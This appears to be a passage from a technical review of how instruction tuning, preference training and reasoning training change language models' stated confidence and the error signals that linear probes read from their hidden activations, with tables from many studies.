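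Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy is the clearest evidence that tuning doesn't always make a calibrated model overconfident. The base model was underconfident, with a stated confidence of 49% and an accuracy of 82.2%. Tuning raised its stated confidence to 90% and left its accuracy unchanged, which greatly improved its calibration.

This improvement is not evidence that the tuned model was better at recognising its errors, because nearly all the miscalibration before and after tuning came from the average level of the ratings. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. For the base model, both were 33.0 percentage points. After tuning, the gap was 8.2 points and the ECE was 8.5. A model that wrote 0.492 for every question would have had the same ECE as the base model.

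Llama's average rating also hardly varied between tests. It was 47% to 49% on all three before tuning and 90% to 92% afterwards, although accuracy differed by more than 13 points between tests in both versions. Calibration improved on the two tests where accuracy was closer to the new average rating than to the old one. It got worse on the third test, MMLU.

On MMLU, the base Qwen2.5-7B model's average confidence was only 12 points below its accuracy, but its ECE was 0.408, so its ratings must have been much too low for some groups of answers and much too high for others. This was still true after tuning, when its average confidence was within 3 points of its accuracy and its ECE was 0.298.

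Answer probability became less well calibrated after tuning in all nine comparisons, so the difference between its ECE and that of stated confidence narrowed in eight of them. After tuning, stated confidence had a higher ECE than answer probability in eight comparisons and an equal one in the ninth. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites earlier work on tuned models in which stated confidence instead became the better calibrated of the two.

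### How the request affects the comparison

The thirty-model study includes the same three pairs, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. The studies differed in both their tasks and their methods of eliciting confidence.

Researchers often show a base model worked examples, each with a question, an answer and a rating, and let it continue the pattern. The thirty-model study gave base models two examples, rated 5 and 6 in one prompt and 4 and 5 in another. It gave tuned models written instructions with a single example rating of 2.

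The researchers chose these ratings after trying many combinations. Two identical example ratings made a base model's own ratings nearly constant, and a very high example rating pushed most of them to between 8 and 10. For each kind of prompt, they picked the settings that best balanced accuracy and correlation with answer probability. The comparison therefore uses different, carefully chosen prompts for the base model and the tuned model.

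Irrelevant wording in a prompt can change the correlation between stated confidence and answer probability by more than the measured effect of tuning. In a test on three models, adding a sentence of praise before the task raised the average confidence rating from 8.4 to 8.8 and lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.13. Irrelevant remarks lowered it to 0.18. The difference between base and tuned models was only 0.05.

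These three models appear to be the same base versions that *Are You Sure You're Sure?* tested. Their average rating was 8.4 out of 10 with worked examples, while their average stated confidence was about 54% without examples, on other tests. The different tasks may explain some of this gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the way confidence is requested can alone make a base model look overconfident or underconfident.

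Using the same prompt for the base and tuned models removes one difference between them, but the prompt can still be familiar to the tuned model and unfamiliar to the base model. Restricting the output to numbers guarantees a usable reply from the base model, but the number may be unrelated to the model's chance of being right.

Some researchers have had to abandon the comparison of stated confidence before and after tuning. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, dropped a planned hypothesis before registering the study because the base version of Llama-3-8B stated no confidence when asked to continue a text. Ghosh and colleagues abandoned their comparison because their base model used two of the five confidence labels almost exclusively.

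When base and tuned models receive different requests for confidence, the measured difference reflects both the tuning and the request. If a base model's ratings still separated its errors well, that information would have to come from the model, because two worked examples contain nothing about which of its answers to new questions are wrong. If the ratings separated errors poorly, the model might lack the information or might not be using the number as a confidence rating. Showing that a tuned model's ratings are useless for finding errors doesn't require a base model for comparison.

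Researchers could isolate the effect of tuning by giving both prompts to both versions of the model. If the tuned version had lower type-2 sensitivity with each prompt, after controlling for accuracy, the difference in prompts would be unlikely to explain the gap.

### Saturation in seven tuned models

Cacioli tested seven tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 524 TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence as a percentage. Cacioli had predicted in the preregistration that more than 60% of ratings would be 95 or higher. The average share across models was 91.7%, and the lowest was 72.4%. AUROC2 ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.683 for Llama-3.1-8B.

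To see how saturation destroys a ranking, suppose a model gives seven right answers and three wrong ones. The first row shows its confidence on a full scale.

| Ratings | Seven right answers | Three wrong answers | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 99, 98, 97, 96, 94, 90, 85 | 95, 80, 70 | 0.86 |
| Everything from 75 up becomes 95 | 95 for all seven | 95, 95, 70 | 0.67 |
| Everything becomes 95 | 95 for all seven | 95, 95, 95 | 0.50 |

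On the full scale, the right answer is rated higher in 18 of the 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In the second row, it is rated higher in only seven. The other 14 pairs are ties, which each count as half, so the total is 14 out of 21. In the last row, every pair is a tie, and no later correction can restore the lost order.

A low AUROC2 from saturated ratings does not show that the model lacks information about its errors, because any coarse scale can lose information that an observer has. For example, if the ideal observer with a d' of 2 has only two ratings and gives the higher one to 91.7% of its answers, its AUROC2 drops from 0.80 to 0.59, which is within the range that Cacioli measured.

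Cacioli makes the same distinction between the ratings and the model's internal state. Averaged over the seven models, ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty, so the few lower ratings were not random. But answer probability was almost useless for predicting an individual model's ratings.

All seven models also failed a screening test that Cacioli adapted from clinical questionnaires. The test rejects a model if more than 95% of its ratings fall on the same side of 50%. This criterion is harsh, because a model that stated 95% for every right answer and 60% for every wrong one would fail despite having an AUROC2 of 1. The share of ratings at 95 or above and the AUROC2 values are better evidence than this test.

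Cacioli then replaced percentages with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the models, from at least 59% with the numeric prompt. In the new prompt, Cacioli told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" and to give no explanation, so most models probably wrote a category without answering the question. The test therefore doesn't show whether verbal categories reduce saturation.

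### Rating scales

Confidence ratings cluster in larger models too. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MMLU, mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini rated 68% of its answers at 100, and 79% of those answers were correct.

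Dai and Wang then changed the scale. The table gives their meta-d' values for three of the models.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.22 |

The 0–20 scale gave the highest value for all six models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, exceeding the value from the usual 0–100 scale by 0.03 to 0.12. Raising the bottom of the scale had a larger effect. On a 60–100 scale, GPT-5.2's meta-d' fell to 1.38.

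Dai and Wang calculate these values by treating correctness as the stimulus, as Cacioli did in the withdrawn analysis, and subtracting the z value of the type-2 false alarm rate from that of the type-2 hit rate. The result is not meta-d' in the usual sense. This shortcut gives different values for the same ideal observer depending on the cutoff for high confidence.

Dai and Wang convert every rating to a value between 0 and 1 and count it as high confidence if it exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 100, which counts as high, but 0.875 (35/40) on a scale from 60 to 100, which counts as low. A model that gave 95 on both scales would therefore seem less confident on the second. Some of the measured effect of the scale may come from this conversion.

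The clustering does not depend on the meta-d' calculation. Models' ratings still clustered on multiples of five even on unusual scales such as 7 to 79. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range. Researchers who compare a base model with its tuned version should therefore use the same scale for both and report how often each model used each value. Dai and Wang tested only tuned models, so their results don't show whether tuning causes the clustering.

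### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, propose that training with reward models leads language models to state high confidence. They made two copies of the same response from RewardBench, a collection of paired responses in which one is better than the other. They added a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 to one copy and a random rating from 0 to 3 to the other. Because the copies differed only in the rating, any difference in reward was due to the rating.

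The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher confidence rating above the other, whether the response was the better or worse of its original pair. DPO models, which can also score responses, did the same. The effect weakened but did not disappear when Leng and colleagues removed the instructions explaining the confidence scale.

Such a preference could produce saturation. Suppose the reward for a response is q + bc, where q is the quality of the answer, c is the stated confidence and b is positive. For any q, the reward is highest when c is at its maximum. A model that learned to maximise this reward would write 10 after every answer, right or wrong.

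Leng and colleagues tested whether training has this effect by comparing supervised models with versions that had also gone through preference training with either PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) or DPO. All the models could already follow instructions and received the same prompts, so the comparison avoids the main difficulty with base models. The table averages their results over six question sets and two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one for step-by-step reasoning.

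| Preference training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, PPO | 55% → 59% | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
| Llama3-8B, PPO with confidence requests | 55% → 59% | 0.39 → 0.40 | 0.56 → 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B, DPO | 46% → 55% | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 59% → 60% | 0.37 → 0.36 | 0.56 → 0.56 |

The two Llama3-8B experiments started from different supervised models. Leng and colleagues found that ratings moved towards the top of the scale after preference training and concluded that PPO made calibration worse. Their Llama figures don't support this conclusion for ordinary PPO. ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, probably because accuracy rose. Average AUROC2 was 0.56 both before and after preference training. The ratings therefore contained little information about errors to begin with, and ordinary PPO and DPO hardly changed that.

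The second row tests the proposed cause more directly. The prompts for ordinary PPO did not ask for confidence, so the reward model could rarely reward high ratings. In the second version, Leng and colleagues added a confidence request to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the biased reward model. AUROC2 fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, although average accuracy was higher than before training.

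In three of the twelve cases, the model gave every answer the maximum confidence rating. When it answered grade-school math problems directly, for example, its accuracy was 10.46% and its ECE was 0.8954. These add up to 1, as they do when every answer gets the maximum rating.

This experiment shows that preference training can remove the little information that stated ratings contain, at least when the training prompts ask for confidence. The effect was smaller in Mistral-7B, which Leng and colleagues trained with a fifth of the learning rate. They did not probe the hidden activations, so the result doesn't show whether those still carried an error signal. They also trained models with a corrected reward, which generally lowered ECE.

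### Models trained to reason

Training on reasoning can have the opposite effect. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of model built on the same Qwen2.5 bases: the ordinary instruction-tuned version, a version trained on long solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and a version that added reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming to the second. The table gives results for competition mathematics (AIME) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

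| Size | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME AUROC2 | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA AUROC2 | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Instruction tuning | 11% | 0.67 | 6.0% | 0.62 | 0.625 |
| 14B | Distillation | 47% | 0.85 | 5.7% | 0.61 | 0.719 |
| 14B | Distillation and RL | 58% | 0.87 | 5.3% | 0.63 | 0.705 |
| 32B | Instruction tuning | 10% | 0.70 | 5.3% | 0.62 | 0.623 |
| 32B | Distillation | 66% | 0.81 | 7.3% | 0.61 | 0.702 |
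| 32B | Distillation and RL | 51% | 0.93 | 6.8% | 0.62 | 0.624 |

On mathematics, the distilled models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better, as measured by AUROC2, than that of the instruction-tuned models. But the distilled models' accuracy was also several times higher, which tends to raise AUROC2 by itself. On SimpleQA, the two groups hardly differed in either accuracy or AUROC2.

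The step from distillation to reinforcement learning allows a true before-and-after comparison. Across two model sizes and six tests, this step lowered the ECE of stated confidence in all 12 comparisons and raised AUROC2 in nine. Higher accuracy cannot explain every gain, because the 32B model's AUROC2 on AIME rose from 0.81 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. The AIME estimate comes from only 60 problems, each attempted five times.

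The step from instruction tuning to distillation is harder to interpret because the models differed in training data as well as training method. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* is better controlled, since every trained version starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and is trained on the same mixture of reasoning problems. But this starting model is already tuned, and Zeng and colleagues did not test the Qwen2.5 base models either.

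The reasoning models also declined to answer far less often than the instruction-tuned models. On the two factual tests together, the 14B instruction-tuned model left 1,136 questions unanswered, compared with 102 for the distilled model and 103 after reinforcement learning. For the 32B models the counts were 2,492, 76 and 63. Declining is another way to express uncertainty, but Zeng and colleagues measured calibration on these tests using only the questions a model attempted. The instruction-tuned models' scores therefore leave out many questions on which they had signalled doubt, while the reasoning models were scored on nearly every question.

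## Error probes before and after tuning

Testing whether the internal error signal remains after tuning requires one error probe on the base model and another on the tuned model, because stated confidence alone cannot show this. Several studies come close to this comparison, but some probe for the truth of given statements rather than for the model's own errors.

### Building an error probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, built error probes for base and tuned models in much the same way as Yuan and colleagues. They labelled each model's own answers right or wrong, leaving out refusals, and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden activations. They chose the layer on a validation set and tested the probe on new questions. They scored it by AUROC2, using the probe's estimate that an answer is right as the confidence.

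The classifier is usually a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which is called regularisation. For activations h and labels z, it minimises

$$\sum_i \ell\bigl(z_i,\ \sigma(w^{\top}h_i+b)\bigr) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where ℓ is the prediction loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because a probe can have more weights than training examples. A layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations, so a probe on it needs 3,584 weights. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, had only 525 training examples for each model they probed. With so few examples, an unpenalised probe could fit the training labels perfectly and still fail on new questions.

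A probe's performance depends on which layer it is trained on. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. Using the last layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.018 to 0.085.

The choice of token can matter even more. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". For the tuned Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues measured an AUROC2 of 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer, but only 0.71 at the last token of the whole response. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the usable signal is concentrated in the answer. Orgad and colleagues also measured 0.76 at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything,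 so an error probe may partly detect hard questions rather than mistakes in particular answers.

Error probes also depend on the task. When Yuan and colleagues applied a probe trained on mathematics problems to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, its AUROC2 was only 0.54 to 0.55. Researchers comparing a base model with its tuned version should therefore train and test both probes on the same task.

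### Error probes and truth probes

A truth probe predicts whether a statement supplied by the researcher is true. Wu and Wei made pairs of statements from a database of facts, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The model only reads the statement, and the label does not depend on anything the model does.

Truth probes are convenient for comparing checkpoints because every checkpoint gets the same statements with the same labels. But a truth probe can miss the model's own mistakes, even if it is right about thousands of other statements. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It will answer "Sydney" when asked, and a truth probe may well rate "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true.

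### Refitting and transferring a probe

Researchers can compare two checkpoints by training a new probe on each (refitting), which tests whether the information is present in both. They can also train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned model, which tests whether the information is still stored in the same direction. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* calls the unchanged probe "frozen".

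A two-dimensional example shows how an old probe and a refitted one can give different results after tuning. Suppose the base model's activations for right and wrong answers have means of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe on the first coordinate has an AUROC2 of Φ(√2), or 0.92. If tuning moves the means to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the old probe drops to 0.50, because the first coordinate no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A refitted probe uses the second coordinate and gets 0.92 again, because tuning changed the direction that separates the means but not the distance between them.

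In this example, if tuning rotates the direction by only 45 degrees, the old probe still works, but its score falls to 0.84. The score is Φ(√2 cos θ), where θ is the angle of rotation and cos θ is a common measure of how similar the old and new directions are.

A failed transfer therefore does not show that the information is gone. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, frozen and refitted probes for information given earlier in the prompt followed different trends during post-training.

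### Truth directions in Llama and Mistral

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used both methods on truth probes. They calculated a "truthfulness direction" for each model by subtracting the average activations for false statements from those for true ones:

$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}.$$

The directions for the base, supervised and final versions of Llama-3.1-8B were very similar. Du and colleagues then built each probe from five sets of statements, on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested it on a sixth. The table shows accuracies averaged over the six possible test sets.

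| Model tested | Its own probe | The base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 89.5% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Instruct | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 86.3% | |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 87.2% | 89.0% |

The base model's probe worked slightly better on the tuned models than their own probes did. This is possible because every probe was tested on a topic it had not been trained on, and a difference of averages does not necessarily find the best direction.

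The transfer results also show that Llama's activations on statements about inventors kept most of the information the probes use after tuning. The base model's probe was 92.7% accurate on the base model's activations and 92.2% accurate on the Instruct version's, even though a probe refitted to the Instruct activations was only 88.7% accurate.

The models' shared training alone does not explain the similarity between their truthfulness directions. Du and colleagues also calculated a direction for refusing harmful requests, and it had very low similarity between the base Llama and its tuned versions. The base model's truthfulness direction, by contrast, could steer the tuned models' true-or-false answers about as well as their own directions could.

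Du and colleagues left a supervised version of Mistral out of the probe results because it did no better than random guessing on these statements. Including it could have been informative, since a probe that still worked on it would have shown that the model contained truth information its answers did not express.

Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons could explain why confidence changes after tuning. These last-layer neurons make a model's output probabilities more or less extreme while hardly affecting which token ranks highest, much like a temperature setting. To identify them, Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and picked the ten whose weights had the most uniform effect across the vocabulary. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weight statistics, so Du and colleagues concluded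 that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. However, they compared the neurons' weights and not their activations, so tuning could still change confidence by activating the same neurons more or less strongly.

### Truth probes at each stage of tuning

In October 2026, Wu and Wei published a comparison covering each stage of tuning in OLMo-3, an open model family. They tested the 7B and 32B models at four checkpoints: the base model, after supervised tuning, after DPO, and the final release. They trained a new probe on each checkpoint with between 32 and a million labelled statements, and tested it on 36,000 others. Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, so lower is better.

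| Model | Training labels | Error, base | Error, three tuned checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14–0.16 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 1,000,000 | 0.111 | about 0.096 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.11 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1,000,000 | 0.072 | about 0.062 |

Post-training lowered the error at every number of labels. With a million labels, the errors of each model's three tuned checkpoints were within 0.002 of one another, so supervised tuning had produced the gain, and preference training (DPO) and the final stage left it nearly unchanged. With 1,000 labels, DPO further lowered the 7B model's error from 0.16 to 0.14 but did not help the 32B model.

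The improvement was larger with few labels. In both models, error fell by about 14% with a million labels and by roughly a quarter to a third with 1,000. Tuning therefore seems to have done more to make the truth of a statement easier for a probe to learn than to add information. Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern. The Instruct version had a lower error than the base model at all seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the curves that Wu and Wei fitted, a base model with 4 billion parameters needs about 140 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, and an Instruct model needs about 8. The figure of 8 is an extrapolation, because the smallest training set had 32 labels.

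Prompt format may account for some of the gain. Wu and Wei presented each statement as a user's message and used the same template for base and tuned models. Tuned models were trained on many such messages, but the format is unfamiliar to base models, which may therefore represent the statements less clearly.

The gain is also small compared with the effect of pretraining. The 7B model's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining to 0.111 in the finished base model, and tuning lowered it by another 0.015.

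Two tuned Qwen models with 27 billion parameters had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 expected from a trend line through smaller base models. Individual models can lie as far as 0.018 from such a line, so these results are not evidence of a loss.

### Error probes in Mistral and Llama 3

Orgad and colleagues (2024) still provide the most detailed comparison of error probes in base and tuned models, though the models they tested are now several generations old. The table shows AUROC2 for Mistral-7B and a tuned version on ten tasks. The probe reads the last token of the exact answer. Answer probability is the lowest probability of any token in the exact answer.

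| Task | Probe, base → tuned | Answer probability, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 0.74 |
| Film roles | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.73 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| HotpotQA with source texts | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 0.68 |
| Search queries with source texts | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.66 |
| Mathematics | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.84 → 0.75 |
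| Pronouns and common sense (Winogrande) | 0.69 → 0.84 | 0.52 → 0.46 |
| Pronouns and gender stereotypes (Winobias) | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.58 → 0.57 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.49 → 0.57 |
| Tone of film reviews | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.83 → 0.84 |

The probe did better on the tuned model in nine of the ten tasks, while answer probability did worse in seven. The average gap between them grew from 0.13 to 0.19. In Llama-3-8B, the probe improved on six tasks and got worse on four, by at most 0.03, and the average gap hardly changed, from 0.15 to 0.17. Orgad and colleagues did not include stated confidence in the comparison.

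TriviaQA gives the fairest comparison for Mistral, because both versions answered 63% of the questions correctly. The probe performed about equally well on both, while answer probability became much less informative after tuning. This would happen if the error signal stayed intact in the hidden layers but reached the output less well. But for Llama-3-8B, answer probability became only slightly less informative on TriviaQA, with a drop from 0.82 to 0.79, similar to the one Cacioli measured in the same model pair.

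Mistral's probe got worse only on mathematics. The model's accuracy there rose from 25% to 55%, so the tuned version made fewer and different errors. The test set was also small, with about 650 problems.

The comparison is not perfectly matched. Orgad and colleagues used different prompts for base and tuned models, and let both answer at any length. They give a version number (0.2) only for the tuned Mistral, so the base model they tested may not be the exact one it was tuned from.

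A researcher who probed only the last token of the response would have concluded that tuning damaged the error signal, the opposite of the main finding. At that token, the probe's AUROC2 on TriviaQA fell from 0.83 in the base Mistral to 0.71 in the tuned one. The score may have fallen only because the tuned model wrote more after its answer, which would put the last token further from the answer.

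### Reinforcement learning on arithmetic

For their Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested how reinforcement learning affects an error probe. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on a single task, Countdown, in which the model has to combine three or four given numbers into an equation that equals a target. A program checks the equation and gives the full reward only if it is correct.

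Reinforcement learning started from a supervised model, not a base model. After 100 steps, the AUROC2 of a refitted probe at the end of the model's reasoning had risen from 0.912 to 0.982. The rise was nearly the same in a table of cross-validated results, from 0.904 to 0.980. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested the probe on 406 problems and kept all attempts at a problem together, so that the probe never saw a test problem during training.

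Accuracy rose at the same time, from 28.6% to 53.5% on a separate set of 50 problems, which could explain some of the increase. Differences in difficulty between problems probably cannot explain all of it, because the average AUROC2 within individual problems also rose, from 0.882 to 0.927. Probes trained on one checkpoint and tested on another still scored at least 0.95, so the signal had largely stayed in the same direction. On a 1.5B model, the probe reached 0.974 after reinforcement learning, but the report gives no earlier value.

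At words expressing confidence, however, such as "Perfect", "got it" and "verified", the probe's AUROC2 fell from 0.887 to 0.852 after reinforcement learning. At random positions in the same reasoning, it stayed at 0.562. The drop is small and has no published confidence interval. Reinforcement learning may have changed when the model writes these words, so the two measurements may not cover comparable points in its reasoning.

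The small model often gave several answers in one attempt. In 490 attempts, it began with a correct equation and ended with a wrong one. The probe's average score for correctness fell from 0.86 at the first answer to 0.15 at the last. Yeung and Ramaswamy take this drop as evidence that the model did not keep a hidden record that its first answer was correct. But the low final score also means that the activations contained a sign of the error while the model was submitting the wrong answer.

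Errors may be unusually easy for a probe to detect in Countdown. The model can calculate the value of its equation as it reasons, so by the end, the text may already show whether the equation reaches the target. Factual answers can seldom be checked this way.

### When the errors change

In all of the error-probe comparisons, each checkpoint writes its own answers, so each probe has to detect a different set of errors. AUROC2 averages over these errors, so it can differ between checkpoints even if their probes are equally good at detecting each kind of error.

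Suppose a base model makes 400 crude errors, such as answering with the wrong kind of thing, and 100 subtle ones. Its probe has an AUROC2 of 0.99 for the crude errors and 0.75 for the subtle ones, so the overall value is

$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.94.$$

Tuning then corrects 375 of the crude errors and none of the subtle ones. Only a fifth of the remaining errors are crude, and the overall value falls to

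$$0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.80.$$

Nothing has happened to the error signal. The tuned model has stopped making the mistakes that were easiest to detect.

Yeats and colleagues trained probes to detect mistakes in tool calls, the structured commands a model writes to use other software. The probes had AUROC2 values of 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes-3. Both models are tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference suggests how large the effects of tuning might be.

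The two models also made different errors. The Instruct model got 47% of its 750 calls wrong, and in 79% of those it supplied the wrong type of data, such as text where the tool expected a number. Hermes-3 got only 16% wrong, and 31% of those errors were of this type. Its probe therefore had fewer and more varied errors to learn from, about 123 before Yeats and colleagues set aside 30% of the examples for testing. On a larger collection of about 35,800 calls, probes on five models, including these two, all scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so the shortage of labelled errors probably explains much of the original gap.

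The same difficulty affects the main evidence that tuning can shrink the internal signal. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with the models they were trained from, using probes to extract uncertainty from the hidden states. Models trained only with reinforcement learning, or only with supervised tuning on worked solutions, lost some of this information, while models that went through both stages gained some.

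These changes match the changes in accuracy. Reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy on TriviaQA in all three models tested, by 6 to 30 percentage points. Supervised tuning alone lowered average accuracy on two factual tests in all five models. Models given both stages became more accurate. Even an ideal observer's confidence identifies errors less well when its evidence about the answers is weaker, so a probe could do worse even if tuning did not specifically damage the error signal.

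The kinds of error changed too. Yao and colleagues describe models that repeated the same flawed reasoning or gave final answers that did not match their reasoning, and these errors may produce different activations than a missing fact does. The gains after both stages are also hard to interpret, because only one of the four comparisons started from a base model and another compared Qwen3-32B with itself, with reasoning on and off. Yao and colleagues show that hidden uncertainty information can decline along with performance, but not that tuning removes it from a model that performs as well as before.

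A better comparison would separate the model that writes an answer from the model that reads it. Both checkpoints would answer the same questions, and the researcher would then run both sets of answers through each checkpoint and record its activations. This is technically simple, as Yeats and colleagues already generated tool calls with one program and used another to run the finished text back through the model and collect the activations. For each set of answers, the two checkpoints' refitted probes would have the same errors to detect. If the tuned model's probe did worse on both sets, the drop could not be due to changed answers. If it did worse only on the base model's answers, the cause might be unfamiliar wording.

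## What a gap between a probe and a stated number shows

When an error probe separates right answers from wrong ones much better than a model's stated confidence does, the model may have information about its errors that it doesn't report, but the gap can also have other causes. Researchers usually measure both in a single tuned model and often conclude that a large gap reflects unreported information. The gap is large on some tasks and almost absent on others.

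### A large gap and almost none

Goel and colleagues found one of the largest gaps, on arithmetic problems with planted mistakes. They tested four tuned models, one both with and without extended reasoning. Their probes detected the planted mistakes almost perfectly, and still had an AUROC above 0.91 on kinds of mistake that were missing from the probes' training data. The models' stated confidence took only two values, one at each end of the scale, and answers were wrong about equally often at both.

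However, the ratings had to predict whether the final answer was wrong, and the probes predicted that no better than chance. Both signals failed to predict wrong answers, so there is no gap between them to explain.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, gave the probe and the stated probability the same target. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to predict news events. It reads news articles, reasons about them, and gives a short answer with a probability. The probe reads the model's activations late in the reasoning. The table compares the two signals in this model and in two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

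| Model | AUROC2, probe | AUROC2, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

In the forecaster, the two signals rank answers equally well, and only calibration differs. In the GLM models the probe also ranks better, but part of its lead may come from answers or probabilities that the models sometimes wrote down midway through their reasoning, where the probe could pick them up. After Sarfati and colleagues removed such responses, the probe's lead in AUROC2 was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash (−0.006 to 0.111). The second interval includes zero, so GLM-4.7-Flash may have no gap in ranking.

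The forecaster's stated confidence may do so well because the forecaster was trained on this kind of question. The three models also differ in size and developer, and the GLM models received better-chosen articles, so the comparison cannot establish whether training is the reason. On a separate set of questions from Al Jazeera, the AUROC2 of the forecaster's stated confidence fell to 0.587.

### Controls for other explanations

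A gap in ranking could come from the probe's training labels, the difficulty of the questions, or information that the model never uses. The table lists controls that separate these explanations from readout failure, in which an error signal is present but does not affect the stated confidence.

| Other explanation | Control | Result if it is right | Result under readout failure |
|---|---|---|---|
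| Labels gave the probe its lead | Fit the model's ratings or text to the same labels | The gap closes | A gap remains |
| The probe fitted chance patterns | Train it on shuffled labels | It scores about as well | It falls to chance |
| The probe reads question difficulty | Probe another model's activations | The other model's probe does as well | It does worse, especially where the models disagree |
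| The text already shows the error | Train a classifier on the text alone | The classifier does as well | It does worse |
| The model never uses the information | Change the activations that carry it | The model behaves as before | Something else changes, such as its corrections, but not its ratings |

### The probe learned from labels

A probe has the advantage of labelled answers, so a fair comparison fits stated confidence to the same labels.

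A probe can be better calibrated than a forecaster's stated confidence just because the probe was trained on labels showing which answers were right. When the forecaster stated 93%, its answers were right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, they were right 44% of the time. Anyone with the probe's training labels could correct these numbers with a conversion table, so the forecaster's higher expected calibration error (ECE) is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

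Sarfati and colleagues ran a test of this kind on competition mathematics. They used a version of Qwen3-8B whose training also rewarded accurate stated confidence, and recalibrated its ratings with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve from rating to accuracy that never slopes downwards. This kind of fitting can remove a gap in calibration but not one in ranking. The recalibrated ratings had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC2 of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, a measure of answer probability.

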